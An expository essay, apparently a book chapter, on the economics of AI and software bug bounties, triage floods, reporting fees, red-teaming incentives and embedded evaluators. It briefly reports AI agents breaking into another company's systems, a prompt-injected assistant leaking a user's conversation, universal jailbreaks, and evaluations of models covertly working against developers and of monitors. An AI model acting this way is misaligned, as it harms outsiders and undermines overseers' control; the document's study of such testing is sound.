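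In March 2026 OpenAI added a second public programme, which *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) describes as covering abuse and safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. A third, private programme pays for universal jailbreaks, according to *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). These are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards in general instead of on a single question. The table compares the three with Google's programme for AI products. The top rewards come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

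| Programme | Pays for | Top reward | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Safety problems that aren't vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | General jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | People without an accepted application |
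| Google, AI products | Abuse and security issues | $20,000 | Prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues |

The $172,000 figure dates from November 2026 and applies only to exceptional findings. An ordinary critical vulnerability in ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, still four times the safety programme's maximum. If searching for either kind of flaw costs $3,000, the entry model predicts ten hunters for the security flaw and two or three for the safety flaw. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft and Anthropic have also started AI bounty programmes.

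The web page with hidden instructions that made an assistant send a user's conversation to a stranger was a prompt injection. OpenAI's safety programme pays for reports of such attacks on agents, which are products that act on the user's behalf, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easy to check. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts, whereas they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance if it worked once in a hundred.

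But an attack that works once in a hundred attempts would still expose about 10,000 conversations if a million people's assistants read the page. Whoever finds it has no clear claim to a reward, even though a fix could be worth far more than the staff time needed to confirm the attack. OpenAI says it may pay for other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a hunter deciding whether to spend $3,000 worth of time can't rely much on that.

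Google's exclusions are broader. According to SecurityWeek, Google wants people to report content-related problems, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but doesn't reward those reports through this programme. In an earlier table of rules, Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, and any issue the company already knew about.

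Jailbreaks and similar failures are hard to fit into a bounty because they often have no single fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes someone has to close, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to useful features. A developer that pays for a vulnerability report can close the loophole, but if it pays for a jailbreak and blocks it, a hunter can change a few words and ask for another payment.

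OpenAI's biology programme limits this problem by setting a fixed challenge and paying for universal jailbreaks, though it may give smaller awards for partial success. In July 2026 it raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it could delay warnings to other developers if the same jailbreak works on their models.

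### Paying for a correction to the documentation

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran an open-ended bounty that paid for reports of flaws other than security bugs. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how 495 participants tested the institute's language model, OLMo. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether each finding called for a change to the model's documentation. Participants earned cash if they showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's intended purpose, capabilities or dangers.

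This approach doesn't require a single repair. Suppose a model gives worse medical answers in Portuguese than in English. Retraining it might take months and might not work, but the developer can add a sentence to the documentation the same day. The panel also only has to decide whether the documentation already covers the behaviour, not whether it is a "bug".

A correction is a public good because everyone can read it, but it protects only the people who do. A hospital may study the documentation before buying a model, but a patient who types a question in Portuguese probably won't, and the model will answer her as badly as before. The panel also consisted of the developer's representatives, who may have been reluctant to publicize their model's weaknesses.

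The exercise showed that a developer can run such a bounty with hundreds of participants. It had no unpaid comparison group, so it can't show how many of the findings were due to the money.

### curl without a bounty

The best-documented case of a bounty overwhelmed by reports comes from curl, a free, open-source program that transfers data over the internet. Anyone can read and reuse its code, and its maintainers estimate that it has around 30 billion installations. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

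For years, over 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent plausible but false reports written by AI tools. If checking a report takes two hours, the time spent for each real vulnerability rises from about 13 hours to more than 40. Stenberg also complained of human reporters who exaggerated minor problems and argued at length. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to make things up.

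The number of reports fell at first, but by late April curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, although it still paid nothing. The reports were also much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, and many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all reporters seemed to be using AI, which now helped them find real problems. One Thursday in May, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, counted 18 new reports within 24 hours, as many as curl would have received in two months two years earlier.

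The reports might have improved even if curl had kept the reward, because more capable AI models came out in February, just after the bounty ended. The case is better evidence that reports can flood in without payment. In the entry model, m is R divided by c, so when AI pushes c towards zero, even a small R attracts many people. For curl, R might now be no more than the credit for finding a flaw in a famous program.

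Google has lowered some rewards to counter the falling cost of finding flaws. It cut some payments for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of their former level, SecurityWeek reported, but expects its total spending on rewards to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If AI tools reduce the cost of finding a flaw from $3,000 to $300, a $30,000 reward attracts a hundred hunters instead of ten, and cutting the reward to $3,000 brings the number back to ten. Google has also shifted its programmes towards flaws that are harder for automated tools to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

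Despite these changes, Google has cut back its bounty for open-source software. In March 2026 it began demanding stronger proof for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. It still accepts reports about attacks on the software supply chain, and has promised an update in early 2027.

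### The flood elsewhere

HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. This was 130% more than a year before, according to Lee (2026) in *Navigating the AI Wave*. Ng, in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, describes similar increases at two platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software. Immunefi's submissions rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026 from the same period of 2025. HackenProof averaged about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times its total for the previous December.

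The number of reports can grow without their quality falling. In an earlier announcement, HackerOne said that submissions had grown by 76% in a year while the share confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%, so the number of real vulnerabilities reported must also have grown by about 76%. In Google's open-source programme, quality fell as reports increased, and curl changed from one pattern to the other within months, so there is no typical ratio of good reports to bad ones.

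AI tools also increase duplication. TechRadar reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Lee sees the same problem in open-source programmes generally, because several researchers run AI scanners on the same public code. The entry model assumed that hunters search independently. If a hundred hunters run the same scanner, they may be no more likely to find a difficult flaw than one would be, and the developer may get a hundred reports of each easy one.

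### An hour that only one report can use

Before anyone starts on a fix, staff triage the reports, sorting them by validity and urgency. The fix is a public good, but staff time for triage is not, because an hour spent on one report can't be spent on another. When anyone can use such a resource for free, people tend to overuse it, as they do fishing grounds and busy roads.

Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 100, 15 of them real. Then automated tools add another 200 reports a week, two of them real. If the team checks 100 of the 300 at random, it will find fewer than six of the 17 real flaws on average. Although more people have reported more flaws, the team confirms less than half as many as before, and the number of unread reports grows by 200 every week.

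The senders have little reason to stop. If an automated report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of being valid, a $3,000 reward makes it worth $30 on average. Even if the team reads only a third of its reports, the sender can expect about $10 for each dollar spent. The sender also doesn't bear the harm when a real report goes unread.

Good reports use up staff time too. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says he confirms a real vulnerability, judges its importance, writes a repair, works out which versions it affects and drafts a public warning. A false report may need only the first of these steps. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (2026), he apologized to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes to the program.

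The maintainers closed the intake for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) recounts that they caught up on features, documentation and rest, and that no emergency arose, although they can't yet tell whether attackers found anything in the meantime. When they reopened, the feared backlog didn't appear. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a new, low-severity vulnerability. A week later, the rate was still rather low. The reason is unclear. Many automated searches in spring may have been working through the same stock of old flaws, but other projects' reports hadn't slowed down.

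During the July pause, curl continued to support its paying customers. Stenberg had thought that worried companies might sign up, but none did, and he concluded that they weren't worried. They may instead have been free-riding, with each company expecting that another's contract would keep the maintainers at work, or that the maintainers would fix anything serious whether or not they were paid. No one asked the companies, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

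The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, pooled money from several software companies to try to solve this problem. According to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026), it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. Giving most of the money to finders made sense when flaws were hard to find, but it makes less sense when finding them takes little effort and maintainers can't keep up. The programme stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 while HackerOne considered other ways to support open-source security.

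Platforms also use AI to expand triage. Lee says HackerOne's AI agents handle close to half of all reports by closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates, and that they match or beat human accuracy on these. In October 2026 HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackenProof uses AI to sort 70% of its reports without human involvement. These are the platforms' own figures about services they sell, and a wrongly closed report may go unnoticed unless the researcher who submitted it objects. HackerOne sends a closed report to a person if the researcher comments on it.

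Faster triage shifts the delay from assessing reports to fixing vulnerabilities. In the year that HackerOne's submissions grew by 76%, the company found that remediation had improved by only 19% and that the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities had reached a record. AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably. In a test published in August 2026 and described by TechRadar, researchers at the security company 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written repairs left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

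### Making the sender pay

A developer can discourage weak reports by charging for them. Let d be the fee, R the reward and q the chance that a report earns the reward. Sending it pays, on average, only if q × R is greater than d, so the sender should go ahead if

q > d/R

With a $3,000 reward and a $60 fee, a report is worth sending only if its chance of earning the reward is above 2%. The automated sender with a 1% chance would now lose an average of $30 per report and should stop. A careful researcher with a 15% chance still expects to make $390 after the fee.

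Firedancer, which develops software for the cryptocurrency network Solana, introduced such a fee in October 2026. Ng reports that researchers who want a bounty must destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report, and they don't get it back even if the report is a duplicate. If the developer kept the fees, it would profit from rejecting reports, and researchers would have less reason to trust its decisions. Destroying the fees avoids this problem, though the project could have used the money to hire staff.

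The threshold depends on the sender's estimate of q, which may be far too high. Someone who believes her AI tool's report of a false vulnerability will pay the fee, at least the first time. The fee can also deter people who are right. If ten hunters have found the same real flaw, each has only a 10% chance of being first. With a $500 reward, a $60 fee is worth paying only if that chance is at least 12%, so none of them should report the flaw. A developer that charges a fee therefore has to keep it low compared with its smallest reward.

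When the reward is zero, no fee is low enough, so fees make sense only for reports that seek a reward.

Stenberg rejected a reporting fee for curl for practical reasons. Collecting small payments from around the world, issuing refunds and handling disputes all take work, and some people with real findings wouldn't or couldn't pay. Cantina, another bounty platform, takes a deposit and returns it if a rejected report was made in good faith. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but someone has to spend time judging whether a mistake was honest.

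Identity checks work by making a ban costly. LWN reported that Stenberg tried banning people who sent curl AI-written reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. Suppose a verified researcher expects to earn $10,000 from future reports, and each invalid report carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban. An invalid report then costs her $500 on average, so if the reward for a valid one is $3,000, she should send only reports with at least about a 14% chance of being valid. If she could simply open a new account, a ban would cost her almost nothing.

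HackerOne began requiring identity checks for its bounties in the third quarter of 2026, but left programmes that accept reports without paying for them open to everyone. The check does little to deter a newcomer who expects no future earnings. It may deter people with good reasons to remain anonymous, such as an employee reporting a flaw in a product her company sells.

Some programmes rely on a researcher's record instead. The maintainers of Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, received over 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than they could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum score based on the quality of past submissions. Newcomers without a score could still report at first, but since 19 February they have had to contact the maintainers through a chat service. This restriction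 could keep out valuable reports, since a few productive newcomers accounted for part of Google's gain in 2024.

### Attackers don't pay the fee

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, examine whether such rules help the companies they're supposed to protect. They extend a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which honest researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Fees, demands for proof and similar rules impose a cost on the researchers, but criminals never submit a report, so they don't pay it. Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching equals the cost of taking part:

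π(n) = c_f

Here n is the number of researchers, π(n) is what each expects to earn, net of the effort of searching, and c_f is the cost the rules impose. π(n) falls as n rises, because more people compete for the same rewards. A higher c_f therefore means fewer researchers, so criminals find more of the flaws first. The company loses more to attacks but spends less on triage.

Oyama and colleagues give an example in which stricter rules reduce the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage is free, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. With a triage burden of 0.2 per unit of search effort, the cost barely changes, rising from 14.95 to 15.01. By extrapolation, the company starts to benefit from the rules at a burden of about 0.21. This threshold is higher for companies that would lose more from an attack, so strict rules are more likely to harm them.

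These numbers don't translate directly into dollars or hours. The model also has no spammers, and deterring them is the main argument for the rules. Every researcher in the pool is an expert, and the number of reports is proportional to the effort they put into searching. A fee that drove away mostly automated junk and few experts would do better than the model suggests.

The comparison with a lower reward is more useful. In the example, a company that can keep adjusting its bounty never gains from the extra rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less. A lower reward saves money, whereas requirements for taking part use up researchers' time or deposits. But a lower reward also drives experts away and raises d/R for any fee that stays the same.

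Demands for proof can also put researchers at legal risk. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys. Some of its reports earned nothing because the reviewers wanted evidence that the keys worked. Getting that evidence would have meant breaking into somebody's system, and a researcher may not have legal protection for that.

### From code to behaviour

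Almost all of this evidence concerns software code, and a model's behaviour differs from code in ways that could ease or worsen the flood of automated reports. Outsiders can scan open-source code as often as they like. They can reach a centrally served model only by sending it requests, which the developer can count, charge for and limit, so bounty hunters can't all run the same scanner over it in private. But anyone with a chatbot can produce thousands of strange answers, and a program can select the worst and write the reports.

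Checking that a model gives a reported answer may be easier than checking a claim about code. Stenberg noted that while AI-written security reports were overwhelming curl, AI-written code changes caused no trouble, because about 200 automatic tests checked each change before a person had to look at it. A model's developer could screen reports in a similar way. If a report includes the full request and the model's exact version, a program can run the request 100 times and record how often the failure occurs. This would also make a 50% reproducibility rule less necessary, since a failure that occurs 5% of the time would appear at least once in 100 runs with more than 99% probability.

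Deciding whether the answer is harmful takes longer. A program that leaks a password has plainly failed, but people can disagree about whether a blunt reply to a question on dieting is harmful. An automatic triage system trained on majority opinion could wrongly close reports like the few that puzzled most of the online workers in Deng and colleagues' study.

The rule of paying only the first finder is also harder to apply, because it is hard to tell whether two findings are the same flaw. This problem would distort a capture-recapture estimate, and in a bounty program it can lead to disputes over payment. The developer can save money by calling a second jailbreak a duplicate, and the hunter can earn more by presenting one jailbreak as two.

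Paying only the first finder is the wrong rule for some flaws, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a duplicate. In the example of the program that wrote up doctors' appointments, the flaw showed only in a cluster of 20 complaints. The developer could pay $25 for each complaint, $500 in total, but people would then have a reason to invent them. Checking each complaint against the stored record of the appointment would expose the invented ones, but it would add to the work of triage.

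## Who tests a model on everyone's behalf, and who pays?

With a bounty, outsiders decide whether a flaw is worth looking for. Developers also pay staff and contractors to try to make a model misbehave, which is called red-teaming, and some governments and charities pay for their own tests. This work can protect everyone the model affects, but whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

### What the developer stands to lose

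Take again the flaw that costs 1,000 firms $500 each and takes 100 hours of testing to find on average. No single firm would look for it. The developer has more reason to, because it loses money whenever the flaw drives a customer away. Let S be what the developer would lose by missing a flaw, and T the average number of hours it takes to find. If an hour of testing costs $20, the developer should continue until another hour is worth no more than that. The chance that it has still missed the flaw by then is

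P(missed) = 20 × T / S

A developer with $50,000 at stake, a tenth of what the firms would lose, tests for 322 hours and misses the flaw 4% of the time. With the whole $500,000 at stake, it would test for 552 hours and miss the flaw 0.4% of the time. The smaller stake does little harm here, but it matters much more for a flaw that takes 10,000 hours to find. A tester with $500,000 at stake would spend about 9,200 hours looking for that flaw and find it 60% of the time. The developer wouldn't start, because its first hour of testing would be worth only $5.

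Some people in the industry think developers' own interests give them enough reason to test. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, calls models that go rogue "an actual business risk". Lawsuits can also make developers pay for harm to outsiders. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

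Developers have also increased their testing without being legally required to. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that they were doing more red-teaming. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the companies' answers for the magazine, thought it unclear whether they would have done this without the promises. If they would have, the increase is due to their commercial interests.

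But a developer's losses from cancelled sales and lawsuits aren't proportional to the harm a flaw causes. Imagine two flaws that each cause $500,000 of damage and take 100 hours to find on average. One puts wrong figures in customers' invoices, and the developer would lose $100,000 when those customers cancelled. The other helps people make deepfakes of strangers, and the developer would lose $5,000 from occasional lawsuits. The developer would spend 391 hours testing for the first flaw, with a 98% chance of finding it, but only 92 hours testing for the second, with a 60% chance. This difference matters because most of the incidents that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified harmed outsiders, as the deepfakes would.

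Finding a flaw can cost the developer money by delaying a launch or frightening customers. Suppose finding a flaw would save $50,000 in lawsuits, but publishing it would cost $60,000 in sales. A developer that has promised to publish everything would lose $10,000 overall, so it does better by not looking. Without that promise, it could look and keep quiet. This is an inference from incentives, since outsiders can't count the tests a company decided not to run.

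### Who else has a reason to look

The table compares the developer with four other kinds of tester. The gains follow from each party's position, and nobody has measured them.

| Tester | What it gains from finding a flaw | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keeps customers, avoids lawsuits | Unreleased versions, training data, users' conversations | Full, including the freedom to stay silent |
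| Large business customer | Avoids its own losses | The product it pays for | Depends on its contract, and it has little reason to publish |
| Contracted red team | A fee and perhaps another contract | Whatever the contract allows, often before release | Often needs the developer's permission |
| Independent researcher | Credit and publications | The same as any customer | Free to publish, but may risk a ban or a lawsuit |
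| Public institute | Protects its own country, gains influence | Whatever the developer agrees to, often before release | Depends on its agreement with the developer |

A large customer may have more at stake than the developer. A bank that expects to lose $2 million from the flaw that takes 10,000 hours to find would search until it had a 90% chance of finding it. Other users would benefit if the bank reported the flaw to the developer. But the bank could instead add a filter to its own system and tell nobody, which would protect only itself. It would also search only for failures that could occur in banking.

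Contractors can cover subjects that a developer's staff don't know well. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre praises companies' internal testers for their expertise and deeper access. But he estimates that AI systems reach about a billion people, and says the internal teams probably lack fluent speakers of some of those people's languages. Unlike unpaid users, hired red-teamers have a reason to test even if they don't benefit from the fix, because they earn money for their hours. The developer must still decide how many hours to buy, and in which languages.

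Independent researchers could add far more testers, including doctors, lawyers and speakers of languages that no contractor covers. Their reward is mostly credit, which goes to whoever announces a flaw first. According to Longpre, finders who aren't sure where to report a flaw tell nobody, others email a single company, and some post on social media to announce it first. Credit therefore gives researchers a reason to hurry, as a bounty does, but they can get it even if the developer fixes nothing.

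### Lowering the price of outside testing

A researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime has to send it the kind of request a criminal would, probably many times and with a program. Developers' terms of service may forbid this. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a developer could read broadly enough to cover ordinary research. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), researchers need protection from lawsuits and account bans.

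Even unlikely penalties can greatly increase the cost of a test. If a researcher spends ten hours on a test at $20 an hour, the work costs her $200. A 2% chance of losing an account worth $5,000 to her other work adds $100, and a 0.1% chance of a legal dispute that costs $200,000 adds another $200. The test then costs her $500 on average, although about 98 in 100 such researchers would face neither penalty.

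Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 paper, also titled *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in which 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed ways to reduce such costs. Researchers would report each flaw on a standard form, stating which system has it, when and how it appeared, which policy it violates and how to reproduce it. For a flaw in the model's answers, they would also state how often relevant requests produce the bad answer, so that staff would not dismiss a rare failure after seeing a few normal answers.

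Developers would offer a safe harbour, promising not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the company's rules for testing. Developers would also accept reports about more than security, allow anonymous reports, and stay in contact with whoever reported a flaw while staff reproduced and fixed it. Many companies offered only an email address for reports. The paper also recommends paying for reports of a wider range of flaws.

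The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for transferable flaws. It would send each report to everyone who could help fix the problem, including model developers, data suppliers and companies that build products on the models. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to wait before telling the public and consider requests for more time. Publishing before the slowest developer has fixed its model puts that model's users at risk, but waiting leaves users of every unrepaired model unaware of the danger.

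Suppose a flaw affects ten developers' models and each repair is worth $50,000 to that model's users. A $20 report that reaches one developer produces $50,000 in benefits, but sending it through the centre could produce $500,000. The finder gains about the same either way. A standard form and a safe harbour make reporting easier and safer for her, but only credit or a bounty increases her reward. The centre would also need funding, and a developer could benefit from its reports without contributing. When the paper appeared, talks with possible partners about a pilot were still under way. FLARE-AI, which Longpre later helped build, does only a small part of the centre's job.

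Safe harbour has moved faster. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard text that companies can adopt for research on AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters commit themselves to:

- treating good-faith AI research as authorised activity
- refraining from legal action over it
- granting limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service
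- supporting researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research

These commitments cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A shop that runs its chatbot on another company's model can authorise tests of the chatbot, but it can't waive the model developer's terms. A researcher who wants to know whether a flaw transfers to ten developers' models needs all ten to adopt these commitments or similar ones. In the example above, full protection would bring the cost of a test back down from $500 to $200, which is still more than most people will spend to help strangers.

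### Waiting for another institution

Transferable flaws also give developers a reason to wait for each other to do the research. Suppose five developers' models share a weakness, finding its cause costs $1 million, and knowing it would save each developer $5 million. In the equilibrium of Diekmann's game, each developer leaves the research to the others 67% of the time, and nobody does it 13% of the time. This is an inference from the theory, not a documented case.

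The theory also assumes that one developer's discovery helps the others. If a company finds the cause of a flaw, it may keep it secret and advertise the safest model, so its rivals would gain nothing by waiting. Developers keep some of what outside testers learn confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted parts of it and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those details concerned research progress rather than flaws, but a description of how a flaw arose in training may also reveal how the company trains its models.

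In the best-documented case of developers dealing with each other's flaws, they cooperated. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well on some jailbreaking tests. Both companies' models struggled to some degree with sycophancy, so two developers could learn about the same kind of flaw from one exercise. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, wasn't available in time.

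Business customers can also leave testing to the developer. Many developers release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they found. Reading the card instead of testing the model may be sensible, because if 1,000 firms each repeated the same 500 hours of tests, they would spend $10 million to learn what one of them could have told the rest. But the developer's tests may not fit the firm's use of the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about untested settings. If every firm assumes that somebody else has checked the model for a use like its own, perhaps nobody has. How often this happens is again a matter of inference.

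People have believed in outside scrutiny that wasn't taking place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 under an earlier name before their release in the first half of 2023. According to the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, many people concerned with AI safety later thought METR still had pre-release access to new models, though it seemed to have had none since. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had to explain that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. There is no evidence that this confusion led anyone to test less. But people can be discouraged from testing when they wrongly believe somebody else is doing it, and nobody except the supposed checker has much reason to correct them.

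### Testing at public expense

A government can pay for tests that no customer would find worthwhile, and can consider harm to people who don't use AI as well as to those who do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. The October 2026 budget gave it an extra £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

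Governments face a version of the five-cent user's problem. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people. If safer models benefited everybody equally, £120 million of testing would have to do more than £12 billion of good worldwide before Britain's own share covered the cost. But Britain has other reasons to pay. The trade association techUK, which had lobbied for the increase, argues in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that the institute provides technical expertise and international influence. Another country can't get that influence by waiting for Britain to do the testing. A government may also want to know first about a flaw that threatens its own hospitals or power stations.

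The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department, so it depends on federal money. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

FedScoop also reports that in 2024 the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American one, under an agreement to work together. That looks more like a division of labour than free-riding, since repeating the same tests would have added little. A government would be free-riding if it funded no testing because it expected Britain and America to do it. It would save money, but it couldn't count on either institute to test the model in its language or against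 its laws. That any government has reasoned this way is also an inference.

Public money also doesn't guarantee access, because only the developer can hand over an unreleased model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Public bodies may also need developers' help in other ways. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a British biosecurity initiative, which is separate from the AI Security Institute. If officials come to depend on such gifts, a developer could gain some influence over them without paying any tester directly.

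### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage can't catch earlier failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

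Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR could publish without prior approval, though Anthropic could remove certain limited information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.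 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level may also publish without approval, but those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it shows.

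Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. In an earlier investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

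OpenAI took longer to carry out its promise. In the meantime, in October, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, even evaluators who work in OpenAI's offices could fail to learn what its staff know.

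On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research is to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the systems that monitor for it.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models during training.

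The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. When Apollo can't independently establish something that employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. METR will set its own priorities within the access it gets, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

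Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right on the published terms, because an employee who studies misbehaviour doesn't normally need the company to choose which colleagues she may question. OpenAI described this as a first phase, so the access may still grow.

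### The cost of an unwelcome report

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, which it pays directly for the evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Each investment would be several times the £120 million that Britain added to its institute's budget.

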